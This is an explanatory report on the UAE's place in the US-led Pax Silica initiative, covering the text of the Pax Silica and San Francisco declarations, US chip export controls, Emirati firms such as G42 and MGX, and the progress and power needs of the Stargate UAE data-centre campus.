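# The UAE in Pax Silica: its position between the American and Chinese AI ecosystems

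## Pax Silica, the UAE and the two AI ecosystems

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperates on supply chains for artificial intelligence (AI), chips, minerals and energy. The US State Department launched it in Washington in December 2025. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined on 14 January 2026, while it was building very large AI data centres with American partners and still had long-standing ties to Chinese technology. Some observers think the UAE has chosen the American technology bloc, whose members rely on one another's technology and restrict a rival bloc's access to it. Others think the UAE is hedging by keeping useful ties with both Washington and Beijing so that it doesn't depend wholly on either.

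### What Pax Silica is

Pax Silica is Latin for "silicon peace", a reference to the material used to make computer chips. Countries join by signing the Pax Silica Declaration, a short political text that is not legally binding. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

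Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, runs the initiative. Shortly after the launch, he said its purpose was to avoid single points of failure, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. A single point of failure is a supplier or country on which everyone depends, so that one war, accident or embargo stops the whole chain. The AI industry has several, including Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and much of modern electronics. The US government worries most about dependence on China. The declaration does not name China, but The Korea Times' *US, Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration amid AI race* (2025) presented the launch as an American effort to counter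 China's growing weight in AI and critical minerals, and most people seem to have read it that way.

The group grew quickly. Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026 and India in February. In an interview for IANS's *AI security* (2026), Helberg put the number of signatories at 24 in late June. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington technology think tank, counts 25 by August. Paraguay became the 26th on 23 October. Separately, 35 countries have signed a statement on AI opportunity, which is about spreading the use of AI and does not make them members of Pax Silica.

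A group this broad is looser than the word "bloc" suggests. Helberg told IANS that it "remains very flexible". IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026) notes that joining sets up a framework for cooperation but does not mean that any particular project has been approved or funded, and this applies to every member.

### The signing in Abu Dhabi

The UAE attended the December meeting in Washington but did not sign. Helberg toured the Middle East a month later. Qatar signed on 12 January, and two days later Helberg and Saeed Al Hajeri, a UAE minister of state, signed in Abu Dhabi, as The National reported in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026). The UAE became the ninth signatory. Helberg said talks with Saudi Arabia, the largest economy in the Gulf, were at an early stage. Saudi Arabia had still not signed by the autumn.

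The two men described the occasion differently. Helberg spoke of the United States and the UAE writing "the code for the next century together", and of a region moving from an order built on oil and gas to "silicon statecraft". Al Hajeri also spoke warmly of the American relationship, telling The National that the UAE would now have access to technology that many countries lack and a faster path for its investments in the United States. But at the ceremony he said that his country's approach to the world "has long been open, balanced and pragmatic" (Ghaith, 2026, *UAE formally joins Pax Silica tech alliance in boost to AI sector*). A government announcing that it had taken a side would not normally call its approach "balanced", but the word is a stock term of Emirati diplomacy, so it is weak evidence that the UAE has not taken one.

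The practical commitments were modest. In the State Department's announcement, reprinted by the business-promotion site UAE Preferred, the two governments agreed to "explore opportunities" for joint projects in 6G networks, computing and data centres, manufacturing, logistics, minerals and energy, but named no project, sum or date. The UAE has remained an active member. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that the UAE was one of ten countries to sign the San Francisco Declaration, a further political text on protecting sensitive technology, in November 2026.

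### The layers of an AI ecosystem

An "American" or "Chinese" AI ecosystem comprises everything needed to build and run AI, along with its suppliers. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, divides AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications (Caixin Global, 2025). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) adds raw materials, components, telecoms networks and the devices people use. The United States appears overwhelmingly ahead if only chips and models are counted, but the contest looks much closer when minerals, power equipment and telecoms are included. For a country that buys most of its technology abroad, seven layers matter: energy, chips, data centres, networks, cloud services, models and capital.

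AI data centres use enormous amounts of electricity, and China is ahead of the United States in supplying it. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast Chinese build-out of power supply and an "electron gap" with the United States. China does not export electricity to the Gulf, but Chinese companies can sell equipment abroad for producing and storing it, such as solar panels and batteries.

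**Chips.** Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised processors working together. Nvidia has roughly 85% of the world market for these chips, according to Fortune (2026). It keeps that share partly because most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to redo much of their work to use another maker's chips. China has its own chip designers, most importantly Huawei. BCG (2026) judges that China is narrowing the gap in computing power but is still well behind.

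**Data centres and cloud services.** A data centre is a building full of chips, and a cloud service rents out the use of those chips over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead this business in most of the world. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are strong in China and also sell cloud services abroad, including in the Gulf.

The American position is weakest in networks. Huawei is the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and the United States has no company that makes the full range. The main alternatives to Huawei are Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, and both countries joined Pax Silica in spring 2026.

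OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the strongest models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) noted in June that Chinese models are closing the gap and cost much less to use. Many are also free to download and run on one's own machines. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that this looked like "the Huawei strategy" again. Huawei spread through the world's phone networks by selling good equipment cheaply.

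**Capital.** American technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022, compared with roughly $67 billion for Chinese ones, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* These are an asset manager's estimates, and the Chinese figure excludes state spending, but the gap is too large for that spending to put China ahead.

China's government wants to have every layer of AI at home, from chips to applications. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, described this to a committee of the US House of Representatives in April as a "full-stack approach". American policy has a similar ambition for the United States and its partners. But the two ecosystems overlap. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American chips and cloud services also give Chinese models a platform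 on which to spread. Nvidia processors in Abu Dhabi can run a Chinese model as readily as an American one. A country can therefore use only American technology in one layer and a mix in the next, so which ecosystem the UAE is in may depend on the layer.

### What the UAE wants, and who acts for it

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates, of which Abu Dhabi is the largest and has most of the oil. For about a decade, the country's leaders have treated AI as a future source of income to replace oil. The government was among the first to appoint a minister for AI, in 2017, and it announced an AI university in 2019. Emirati researchers have produced language models, including Falcon Arabic, partly because most large models had been trained mainly on English text.

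The current plans are much bigger. G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI group, is building a campus of AI data centres in the emirate with American firms. Its planned capacity is five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The country's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, also wants half of all federal government operations to run on agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) describes both plans and opens by saying that the UAE is "all in on the United States" in AI. Jawaher Almheiri is the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, so her job includes saying such things to Americans, but "all in" implies a much closer alignment with the United States than "balanced" does.

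The UAE's main AI companies are G42, Core42 and MGX, all based in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a holding company with businesses including data centres, AI models and health care, and it once had close ties to China. Its cloud and computing subsidiary, Core42, runs data centres in the UAE and the United States. G42 and Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, founded MGX in 2024 to invest in AI. Mubadala, SoftBank of Japan and Temasek of Singapore are also founding members of a Pax Silica investor consortium that Helberg announced in March 2026, whose members together manage more than $1 trillion (The National, 2026).

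All of these companies have close ties to the state. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the country's national security adviser, chairs both G42 and MGX. When Al Hajeri led the UAE's delegation to the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, it included G42, Core42 and MGX alongside the telecoms regulator, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. In Abu Dhabi, a company's choice between an American and a Chinese supplier is close to a government decision, whereas in most countries it is a commercial matter that the government may try to influence. This makes it easy for Washington to strike a deal with the UAE, because a few people can commit the whole sector, but those people could also change course without having to persuade anyone else.

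### Why an American licence matters

The UAE has plenty of energy and capital but lacks advanced chips, the processors for training and running AI that are powerful enough to fall under US export controls. A five-gigawatt campus would need roughly a million of them or more. Mubadala owns most of GlobalFoundries, a large American chip manufacturer, but that company does not make processors of this kind. The UAE therefore has to import them, in practice mostly from Nvidia. US controls apply to American technology even when it is manufactured abroad, so they cover a chip that Nvidia designs in California and a Taiwanese company makes. To export a controlled chip, the seller needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these controls. Other departments take part in the review. Washington can approve a shipment,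 delay it, attach conditions or refuse it, and because new chips replace old ones every year or two, the UAE has to stay on good terms with Washington to keep buying them. The UAE Embassy in Washington publicly welcomed a White House decision to authorise chip exports as a milestone in relations between the two countries, treating it as a diplomatic matter as well as a commercial one. Since July 2026 a new BIS rule has made buying much easier by letting certain named recipients in the UAE get advanced chips without individual licences, but Washington can change that rule.

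Pax Silica is not part of this system. Its members say they will try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, observed in March that the offer had no licensing attached. The UAE's main AI agreement with the United States is also older than Pax Silica and separate from it. The two governments settled it in May 2025, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*.

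### Promises, access and sacrifices

Arguments about the UAE's "positioning" tend to run together three questions that need different evidence.

The UAE's commitments depend on the texts it signed and how firmly they bind it. A strongly worded declaration with no means of enforcement does not have the force of a contract, but it can still matter because breaking it in public would embarrass the government and annoy Washington.

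Licences, rules and deliveries are evidence of what access the UAE gained to chips, investment approvals and a seat in the discussions, but it is difficult to work out what caused them. According to Almheiri, advanced American chips arrived in the UAE in May 2026, four months after the country signed Pax Silica. But the US government had already approved advanced chip exports to G42 before January, so the signature cannot have been the condition for that approval, though it may have affected later ones.

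The two readings differ most on what the UAE gave up. If it has joined a bloc, it should have given up Chinese suppliers, partners or customers that it would otherwise have kept. If it is hedging, it will have given up only as much as the Americans insisted on. This is the hardest of the three to establish from outside, because companies announce the chips they receive but seldom the Chinese contracts they turn down. Two months after the ceremony in Abu Dhabi, the Carnegie Endowment still cited the UAE as a traditional American ally that increasingly worked with China on its AI capacity.

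## What the UAE's signature commits it to

The UAE did not violate its Pax Silica commitments by continuing to work with China on AI after it joined. The declaration that Al Hajeri signed in January 2026 has fewer than 500 words, names no country and does not forbid any purchases. It mostly states beliefs and intentions, and each government decides how to act on them. The San Francisco Declaration, which the UAE signed ten months later, is more specific about what needs protecting but has no more legal force.

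### The text of the Pax Silica Declaration

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text in *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). It has twelve short paragraphs. The first three are about the state of the world and don't require a government to change anything. In them, the signatories affirm that they want prosperity, technological progress and economic security. They recognise that these goals require reliable supply chains, that AI is changing the world economy, and that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security.

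In the next paragraphs, the signatories "encourage efforts to partner" on software, the most capable AI models, networks, computing and semiconductors, advanced manufacturing, logistics, mineral refining and energy, which covers nearly every layer of an AI ecosystem. They want to draw on private industry's money and to work together on "investment security", which in practice mostly means screening foreign investments for risks to national security. They also support "a shared and trusted ecosystem of AI developers and vendors". None of this comes with a budget or timetable.

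The eighth paragraph, on suppliers, is the first to bear on Chinese technology. The signatories believe that economic security "requires reducing excessive dependencies" and forging links with "reliable partners and suppliers committed to fair market practices". But the text does not define "excessive", "reliable" or "fair", or list which suppliers qualify. A country that buys network equipment from both Huawei and Ericsson could reasonably say that it depends excessively on neither, and this kind of hedging is consistent with a literal reading of the paragraph.

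In the same paragraph, the signatories promise trusted partners access. This is the declaration's only promise to deliver anything, and the UAE stands to benefit from it. But the signatories only "endeavor" to provide that access, so the United States could refuse a shipment of chips to Abu Dhabi without breaching the declaration.

The signatories also object to unfair trade, namely "non-market practices", overcapacity and dumping (selling goods abroad below cost or below their price at home). These are the standard American and European complaints about subsidised Chinese industry, so they are fairly clearly aimed at China. They fit the UAE's interests poorly, because it imports most of its technology and cheap Chinese solar panels and batteries benefit it more than they threaten it.

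On security, the signatories say they should help one another enforce "our respective policies" for keeping outsiders from gaining "undue access, influence, or control" over sensitive technology and vital infrastructure. "Respective" means that each government enforces its own policies, so if the UAE has no policy against a particular Chinese supplier, it has nothing to enforce against that supplier.

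In the declaration, the signatories "intend" to strengthen their security cooperation, including by "taking complementary actions as appropriate". They also "seek to build and deploy trusted information networks", such as fibre-optic cables and data centres. This is the declaration's closest reference to Huawei, and it leaves the UAE free to decide which networks it trusts.

### A harder version of the same text

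A tougher version of the declaration was circulating in December 2025. The news site NE Global printed what it presented as the complete text in *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. Its wording differs from Japan's copy in several places, nearly all about China.

| Subject | NE Global's version | Japan's version |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies to reduce | "coercive dependencies" | "excessive dependencies" |
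| Overproduction | "state-backed overcapacity" | "overcapacity" |
| Unfair trade practices | those "of third countries" | no mention of third countries |
| Threats to sensitive technology | "countries or entities of concern" | no mention of who poses the threat |
| Networks | "only trusted information networks", free from control by countries or entities of concern | "trusted information networks" |

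NE Global's version is probably an earlier American draft. It has a garbled sentence and an extra paragraph about President Trump's call for a new era of economic diplomacy, which other governments are unlikely to have written. NE Global also lists the Netherlands and the UAE among the December signatories, though neither signed then, so it may have worked from material prepared before the ceremony. The Lithuanian government's later copy of the *Pax Silica Declaration* matches Japan's word for word, so the wording seems to have stayed the same as new members joined. The UAE therefore almost certainly signed the softer text.

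The differences matter a good deal for the UAE. Calling a dependency "coercive" accuses the supplier of using it as a threat, while "excessive" describes only its degree. "Country of concern" is the US government's usual term for China and a few other rivals, so a promise to build "only" networks free from such countries' control would have come close to a ban on Chinese equipment in sensitive places. The UAE has Huawei equipment in its national networks, so its government would have found that promise hard to sign, or would have had to start replacing the equipment.

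It is unclear which governments asked for the changes. But if NE Global's text was a draft, the negotiators considered an exclusive commitment and dropped it, so the lack of any rule against buying from China was deliberate.

### What "non-binding" means

*Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) described the declaration as non-binding. Governments that sign a non-binding declaration state shared political aims without taking on legal duties. The Pax Silica Declaration lacks the wording usually found in binding agreements, such as statements that governments "shall" do something and clauses on when the agreement takes effect, how to settle disputes and how to leave.

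If the UAE ignored the declaration, no court could hear a complaint and no penalty would follow automatically. Other members could protest, leave the UAE out of joint projects or stop inviting it to meetings. Choosing other partners is more or less the only sanction the declaration leaves Helberg. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Signs Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) quotes him as saying at the signing in Abu Dhabi that "we are currently making the choices about who we partner with".

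A treaty creates duties under international law, usually once each country has ratified it. If the UAE breached a treaty duty, the other parties could demand that it stop and repair the damage. For a serious breach, they could suspend their own duties under the treaty. They could also take the UAE to arbitration or an international court if it had agreed to that in advance.

BIS grants an export licence to the seller under American law, usually with conditions about who may use the goods and where. The licence is not an agreement between governments. If an Emirati data centre operator ignored those conditions, BIS could revoke the licence, seek fines or cut the operator off from American technology. These powers don't depend on Pax Silica. Because the UAE's AI plans depend on Nvidia's chips, these penalties are a far more serious threat than a diplomatic complaint.

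The Pax Silica Declaration does not require members to pass laws that match its aims. Such a law would turn those aims into rules inside the UAE. Britain, which has signed both declarations, passed a telecoms security law of this kind in 2021, more than four years before the Pax Silica Declaration. It used the law to order operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. An Emirati operator that ignored a similar law would have to answer to Emirati regulators and courts. If the UAE government stopped enforcing the law, Washington could object but could not enforce it.

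Pax Silica's lack of legal force is one of the main complaints about it. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are not members.

American promises to the other members are no firmer. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund and hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that this announcement did not appropriate any money. The publication could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had provided or the department had spent. The declaration also does not oblige Abu Dhabi's funds to contribute.

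The text is also loose enough for each member to read its own policy into it. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the EU's signature as a contribution to Europe's "tech sovereignty", shortly after the Commission had adopted measures to build up the EU's own chip supply. Singapore's representative talked about using AI for the public good, according to Ng. The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, called Pax Silica part of a "stable, secure foundation for the Silicon Age". At the signing, Al Hajeri described the UAE's approach as "balanced", which was no looser a reading of the text than the EU's later one.

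### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a meeting Helberg convened, which the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The signatories were the seven countries that had founded Pax Silica in December 2025 (Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Most of Pax Silica's 26 members were not among the first to sign.

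Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) sets out two shared definitions, which are the main advance on the earlier text. The State Department now writes "super intelligence" (SI) where the Pax Silica Declaration has "AI", but the supply chains are the same. Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials, knowledge, components, production inputs and manufacturing capabilities that those supply chains need. They include anything that would give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if stolen or obtained illicitly.

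Critical infrastructure covers the physical and digital systems that support the supply chains and essential services, including ports, terminals, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms used to manage them. The concern is that disruption, hostile control or exposure of the data passing through them could seriously harm the signatories' economies.

These definitions cover much of what the UAE is building or already runs. The chips in Abu Dhabi's data centres count as sensitive technology, and the most capable AI models that run on them probably do too. The power supply for the five-gigawatt campus, the country's mobile networks and its container ports count as critical infrastructure.

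The San Francisco Declaration is also much more explicit about technology leaking to rivals. The Pax Silica Declaration referred only to "undue access, influence, or control". The San Francisco Declaration names theft, illicit transfer and acquisition by hostile actors, and it covers knowledge as well as goods, so an engineer who takes a design abroad is as much a concern as a smuggled crate of processors. Combs, reporting for The National in Abu Dhabi, also presented the declaration as an effort against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology.

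The signatories affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all" and describe themselves as "aligned partners". A government that wanted to keep an equal distance from Washington and Beijing would not have chosen the word "aligned", which is hard to reconcile with "balanced". China's official Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the group an "exclusive small circle". Sky News Arabia, which is based in Abu Dhabi, told Arabic readers in the explainer *ميثاق تكنولوجي جديد.. ما هو "إعلان سان فرانسيسكو" وما أبرز بنوده؟* that the ten countries had pledged to protect sensitive technologies.

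The pledge still has little legal force. A transfer is "illicit" only if it breaks a rule, and the signatories have not agreed on the rules. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), notes that there is no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limit on exports to China. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) adds that the declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and that any specific measures will depend on later decisions by the participants.

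This hardly matters for an American chip in the UAE, because US export controls already settle the question. It matters more for technology that the UAE develops itself or buys elsewhere, where Emirati law decides which transfers are illicit. The signatories also have not said who counts as hostile. Bureaucracy Times confirms that the text does not name China, and the UAE, which has had a "comprehensive strategic partnership" with China since 2018, is unlikely to consider it hostile.

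### The five working groups

The signatories also proposed five working groups, which are supposed to turn all this into practical cooperation. Their subjects are:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important sectors of the economy
- supply-chain cooperation across the layers of AI technology
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

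The group on security and resilience seems the natural place to discuss illicit transfers. The group on hubs may interest the UAE more, since Dubai has one of the world's busiest container ports and re-exports many goods. That trade also makes the country a plausible route for smuggled chips, so a secure hub there could suit both governments.

It is too early to say what the groups will do. Times of Oman calls them "proposed", which seems right for now. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026) reports that the participants "will establish" them and quotes Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, as saying that the countries are now turning a shared vision into practical steps. The State Department similarly claims that Pax Silica now has "a common baseline and a path to act on it". But Bureaucracy Times found that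 the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments and how outsiders could judge the results.

A separate American project gives some idea of what a serious measure against illicit transfers would involve. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for a cargo-checking system called the Silicon Highway, offering up to $50 million. The system would start in Panama, which had joined Pax Silica in June. It would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to compare manifests, customs declarations and shipping records. Inspectors could concentrate on suspicious cargo, and qualifying shipments would pass through faster.

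Signing the San Francisco Declaration does not subject containers in Dubai to inspection. The department has said it may extend the system to other countries, and the UAE would be an obvious candidate. Even then, customs decisions would still be subject to each country's laws and to separate implementation agreements, as Bureaucracy Times explains.

Some European governments nevertheless thought that signing might constrain them. Three days before the ceremony, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported opposition to the American plans. According to Guancha, some EU members feared that Washington's proposed rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy and regulation.

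The resistance to the declaration suggests that it has some substance. The main disadvantage of signing is probably a weaker position in future arguments with the Americans. A government that has agreed that ports and phone networks are a shared security concern will find it harder to tell them, a year later, that its choice of supplier is none of their business. The UAE accepted that disadvantage as one of the first ten signatories.

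### The Netherlands, which restricted China before it signed

The Dutch case shows that a signature may have little to do with restricting China. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. Dutch officials took part in the first Pax Silica summit in December 2025, but their government did not sign the declaration.

By then the Netherlands had been restricting ASML's sales to China for years. It has never let the company ship its most advanced machines there, and since 2023 it has required licences for some older ones. ASML would face penalties under Dutch law for breaking these rules. So the Netherlands, which had not signed the declaration, was doing more to keep chipmaking technology from China than most of the signatories.

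The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 with Germany, Greece and the EU, according to *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), from the Swedish edition of the electronics trade site Evertiq. The Dutch may have preferred to join with the EU, although Sweden and Finland had signed in the spring without waiting. The declaration did not change the rules for ASML. In November, Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Netherlands was due to sign the San Francisco Declaration a week after the first ten countries. It is unclear whether it did.

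The UAE signed within five weeks of the launch, but its signature did not oblige it to adopt any rule like the Dutch ones. The list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of which countries belong to a technology bloc. National rules and purchases are better evidence, and by those measures the Netherlands would have counted as part of the bloc half a year before it joined Pax Silica.

### A UAE telecoms company that renews a Chinese contract

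Suppose an Emirati telecoms company renews a contract with a Chinese supplier for mobile network equipment. The company has signed neither declaration, but the state owns large stakes in both of the country's main operators, so the government could not easily claim that it had no part in the decision.

The government could easily defend the contract under the Pax Silica Declaration. It could say that it has tested the equipment and trusts it, that the operator also buys from European suppliers and so isn't excessively dependent on China, and that the contract complies with Emirati policy. Washington might not believe that the UAE trusts the equipment, but the declaration contains no standard for proving the UAE wrong.

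The San Francisco Declaration would make a conversation between the United States and the UAE about Chinese network equipment more awkward. It lists communications systems as critical infrastructure, and hostile control and exposed data are what American officials say they fear from such equipment. The UAE has also agreed that protecting critical infrastructure is "a shared endeavour", so it could hardly refuse to discuss the matter, though it could answer that the supplier is not hostile. The ten governments have created no body that could rule on the question. Within Pax Silica, the United States could at most raise it in the working group on security, if that group exists by then.

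Any real penalty would have to come from American export controls, and would depend heavily on the details of the contract. A contract for ordinary phone-mast equipment would probably not put the UAE's chip supply at risk by itself, though it might make officials in Washington more cautious about the next approval. But a contract that gave Chinese engineers access to the network inside a data centre full of Nvidia processors might breach the conditions on which the United States had allowed the chips to go there. BIS could then act against the companies involved without mentioning either declaration. If the UAE did cancel such a contract, it would more likely be for fear of losing the chips than because of anything it had signed in Abu Dhabi or San Francisco.

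## What "trusted partner" means: what the UAE offers and what it gets besides chips

"Trusted partner" is a political description that both American and Emirati officials apply to the UAE. Officials in Washington use it for a government that they expect to keep American technology safe and to invest on the American side. No statute defines the term, so they could stop using it without repealing a law.

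Emirati officials don't quite agree on where the trust comes from. At the signing in January 2026, Al Hajeri told The National that joining Pax Silica "gives you the confirmation that you are a trusted partner". Almheiri, the commercial attaché in Washington, thinks trust builds up "transaction by transaction" over many years. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) describes the country as a "trusted global partner" in responsible AI, a phrase general enough to apply equally well to its ties with China. Almheiri's view is closest to how the US government behaves.

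US law has categories for favoured countries and companies, but different offices run them for different purposes. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, a military designation that only India shared at the time. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that this designation does not authorise any exports by itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which sorts countries into groups for export control, moved the UAE into a better group in July 2026 but kept the most useful privileges for government bodies and companies on an approved list. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for security risks, gives favoured status to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, but not to the UAE.

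Signing the Pax Silica Declaration does not put a country into any of these categories. BIS justified its July rule by citing the defence partnership, the UAE's support for American security interests, its promises to protect American technology and the May 2025 framework. Pax Silica is not among the reasons Morgan Lewis lists. Washington can therefore trust an Emirati company for some purposes but not others. G42 can receive Nvidia's best processors without a licence and still face a full security review if it tries to buy a small American chip designer.

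### Capital, land and power

The UAE's money is its easiest contribution to verify. *Mubadala commits 44% of portfolio to US interests* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Mubadala has 44% of its portfolio in the United States and more than 80 direct investments there. Zawya's *Abu Dhabi's MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund* reports that MGX has raised $49 billion through a fund focused on AI and is aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. Almheiri adds that the UAE is investing in Anthropic and xAI, and that Core42 is tripling its US data centre capacity.

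Some of this investment was a condition of getting the chips. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the UAE agreed in May 2025 to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In return it would get Nvidia's chips and other American technology. But a sovereign wealth fund of Mubadala's size would hold a lot of American assets in any case, because the United States has by far the largest capital market, so the 44% is weak evidence of a political choice. Stakes in particular AI companies are somewhat better evidence.

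American AI companies are also short of places to put their chips. A large data centre needs land, a grid connection and a lot of electricity, and getting all three in the United States can take years. The UAE has empty desert, its own gas, plenty of sun and a nuclear plant with four reactors, and its government can approve a site quickly. *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, presents the Emirati sites partly as a way to ease America's shortage of computing power.

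Officials also emphasize the country's location. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), so American cloud companies could serve those people with little delay. Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, has talked about reaching four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) notes that this is an estimate of potential reach and that G42's announcement does not name any overseas customers. The argument from distance is also somewhat weak. Sending a question from Mumbai to Europe instead of Abu Dhabi adds perhaps a tenth of a second, while a large model often takes several seconds to answer. Local laws on where data may be stored probably matter more than distance.

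### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

The two governments announced G42's five-gigawatt campus, officially the UAE-US AI Campus, in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The plan was for a site of ten square miles with nuclear, solar and gas power.

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt. Khazna Data Centers, a G42 subsidiary, is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. G42 probably owns the chips that OpenAI will use, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres.

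The customers will mostly be American. The Commerce Department's announcement reserves the campus's computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon). In effect, G42 is paying for the campus but needs someone else's consent to choose its customers. Microsoft has invested $1.5 billion in G42, has a seat on its board and is its biggest customer, and SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft to be first in line for the new chips.

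Estimates of the one-gigawatt cluster's cost vary widely. A press release reproduced in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) puts it at up to $10 billion, Reuters at $30 billion and Epoch AI at $37.9 billion. The lowest figure probably leaves out most of the chips, since Epoch AI estimates $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts alone.

Those first 200 megawatts are late, though not by much so far. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, said they would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June the target was the end of the year (TradeArabia, 2026, *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi this*). In late October G42 still expected to start in 2026 but gave no date. IT Business Net's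 17 November press release describes the phase as "supposed to be live this year".

Epoch AI's entry of 18 November lists the site's current computing power as zero and projects 200 megawatts for December. The zero is weak evidence, because Epoch AI's latest satellite image was a year old by then. That image shows two partly completed buildings and no clear sign of work on any others. Almheiri wrote in July that the campus would bring its first 500 megawatts online in 2026. That is two and a half times what G42 was promising, and it looks wrong unless she was counting other data centres.

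The rest of the cluster is further off. In October 2025, G42 expected to finish the full gigawatt in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's median estimate is earlier, January 2028. Maccioni reported for Reuters that the other four gigawatts were still under discussion in October 2025. The war with Iran has since made their location uncertain.

Electricity could cause further delay. IT Business Net's press release comes from a company with no particular standing on the subject, but it shows its calculations. Cooling and other overheads add about 18% to the computers' power use, so 200 megawatts of computers need about 236 megawatts from the grid. Running at full load for a year, they would use 2.1 terawatt-hours (TWh). All the data centres in the UAE used about 3 TWh in 2025, out of national demand of 173 TWh. The full five gigawatts would use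 almost 52 TWh, or 30% of that demand. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the share at a quarter, which matches the same calculation without the 18% for overheads.

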